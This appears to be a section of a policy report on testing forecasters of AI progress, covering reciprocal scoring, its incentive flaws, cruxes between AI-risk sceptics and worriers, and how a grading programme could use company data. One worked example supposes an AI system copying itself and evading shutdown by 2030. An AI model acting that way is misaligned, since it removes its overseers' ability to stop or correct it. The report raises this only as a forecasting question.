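Even a fair general test may not identify people who can forecast AI. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The centre should therefore report scores on AI questions separately.

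### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Scores cannot motivate anyone to forecast extinction honestly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a company that will pay its adviser next quarter unless it goes bankrupt first. The adviser's best strategy is to put the risk of bankruptcy at zero, because a bankrupt company won't pay, whatever the forecast was.

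Reciprocal scoring lets organisers pay forecasters before the outcome is known. They divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess about its median should be the same as her best guess about the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group earned rewards for accuracy, another earned rewards for predicting superforecasters' answers, and the third had neither incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. In another study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths. They largely agreed on how to rank the policies,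 and Karger and colleagues thought the ranking still looked sensible in hindsight.

Lehmann points out that participants in the first study were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom the organisers had scored against the truth, so the study did not test two groups predicting each other. In a contest about extinction, nothing would tie either group's answers to the truth.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on an answer that took little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody could gain by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues suggest including at least one person whom the others know will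 do the work.

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore what only they know. Large groups reduce this problem if others can find the same information. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding an AI company's confidential test results, so an employee who knew them would score better by forecasting as if she did not.

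Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers that nobody can check, and considers the evidence too weak to recommend using any of them in policy yet. In one encouraging study from the review, Atanasov and colleagues found that a related method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. A testing centre could try reciprocal scoring on three-year AI questions and check the results once the outcomes are known. If the method worked, that would be some reason to use it for longer-range questions, but it would not show that an estimate of extinction risk was accurate.

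### Early signs that both camps accept

People who disagree about the distant future can also look for cruxes, which are questions about nearer events whose answers would change their minds. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project in which 22 people looked for cruxes about the risks of AI.

Useful cruxes are hard to find, partly because only events that a sceptic thinks unlikely can raise her estimate of a risk by much. Suppose she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the chance that an AI system will copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030 at 10%. If that happens, her estimate can rise to at most 1%/10% = 10%, and only if she thinks a catastrophe is impossible without it. For an event she considers 50% likely, the limit is 2%.

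The best cruxes are events that worried people expect and sceptics do not, because one camp will have to change its estimate considerably whether or not the event happens. The AI 2027 team and their critics could not find any for the next few years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose testing how well forecasters predict which questions others will find informative. This might help find better cruxes but, like reciprocal scoring, it works poorly if everyone shares a mistaken view of what matters.

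In a promising example from biosecurity, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that, according to 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. This is clear evidence that they underestimated AI progress, but it does not show whether the risk rose two- to fivefold, because such epidemics are too rare to measure the change.

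Before they know the answer, both camps should write down how much each possible result would change their estimates. Otherwise either camp could decide afterwards that the sign had never mattered.

### Running the programme

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have the most relevant experience, but both also publish forecasts about AI. One of them could organise the questions, while a university or a national statistics office kept the archive and appointed the graders. Government AI institutes could help test unreleased models but should not grade forecasts their governments have used to justify a policy.

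Several parts of the programme already exist. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a main tournament every four months and $175,000 a year in prizes, so regular live testing need not cost much. However, its questions cover many subjects and resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about AI's effects as far ahead as 2040. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes dated forecasts from experts, Metaculus users and three AI forecasting companies, and shows which questions changed afterwards. The main things still missing are an outside body to run frozen models of AI progress and a fixed trend baseline on the same questions.

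AI companies would have to supply much of the data for grading forecasts. Graders need to know how much computing power the largest training runs used, how internal models scored on agreed tests and how many serious incidents occurred. They also need a standard measure of how much AI speeds up research. Recent estimates of the speedup in programming alone range from 1.04 times, the low end of METR's results, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. A forecast that AI would double programmers' speed could be too high or too low, depending on which figure the graders used.

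Companies could give sensitive figures to the graders in confidence and allow publication a year or two later. OpenAI's release of its loss figures in November 2026 shows that a company can share such data, but OpenAI chose the measure and the date. A testing programme would need a fixed schedule, because companies that can choose when to report may leave out embarrassing results. California and New York could add such a schedule to their transparency laws.
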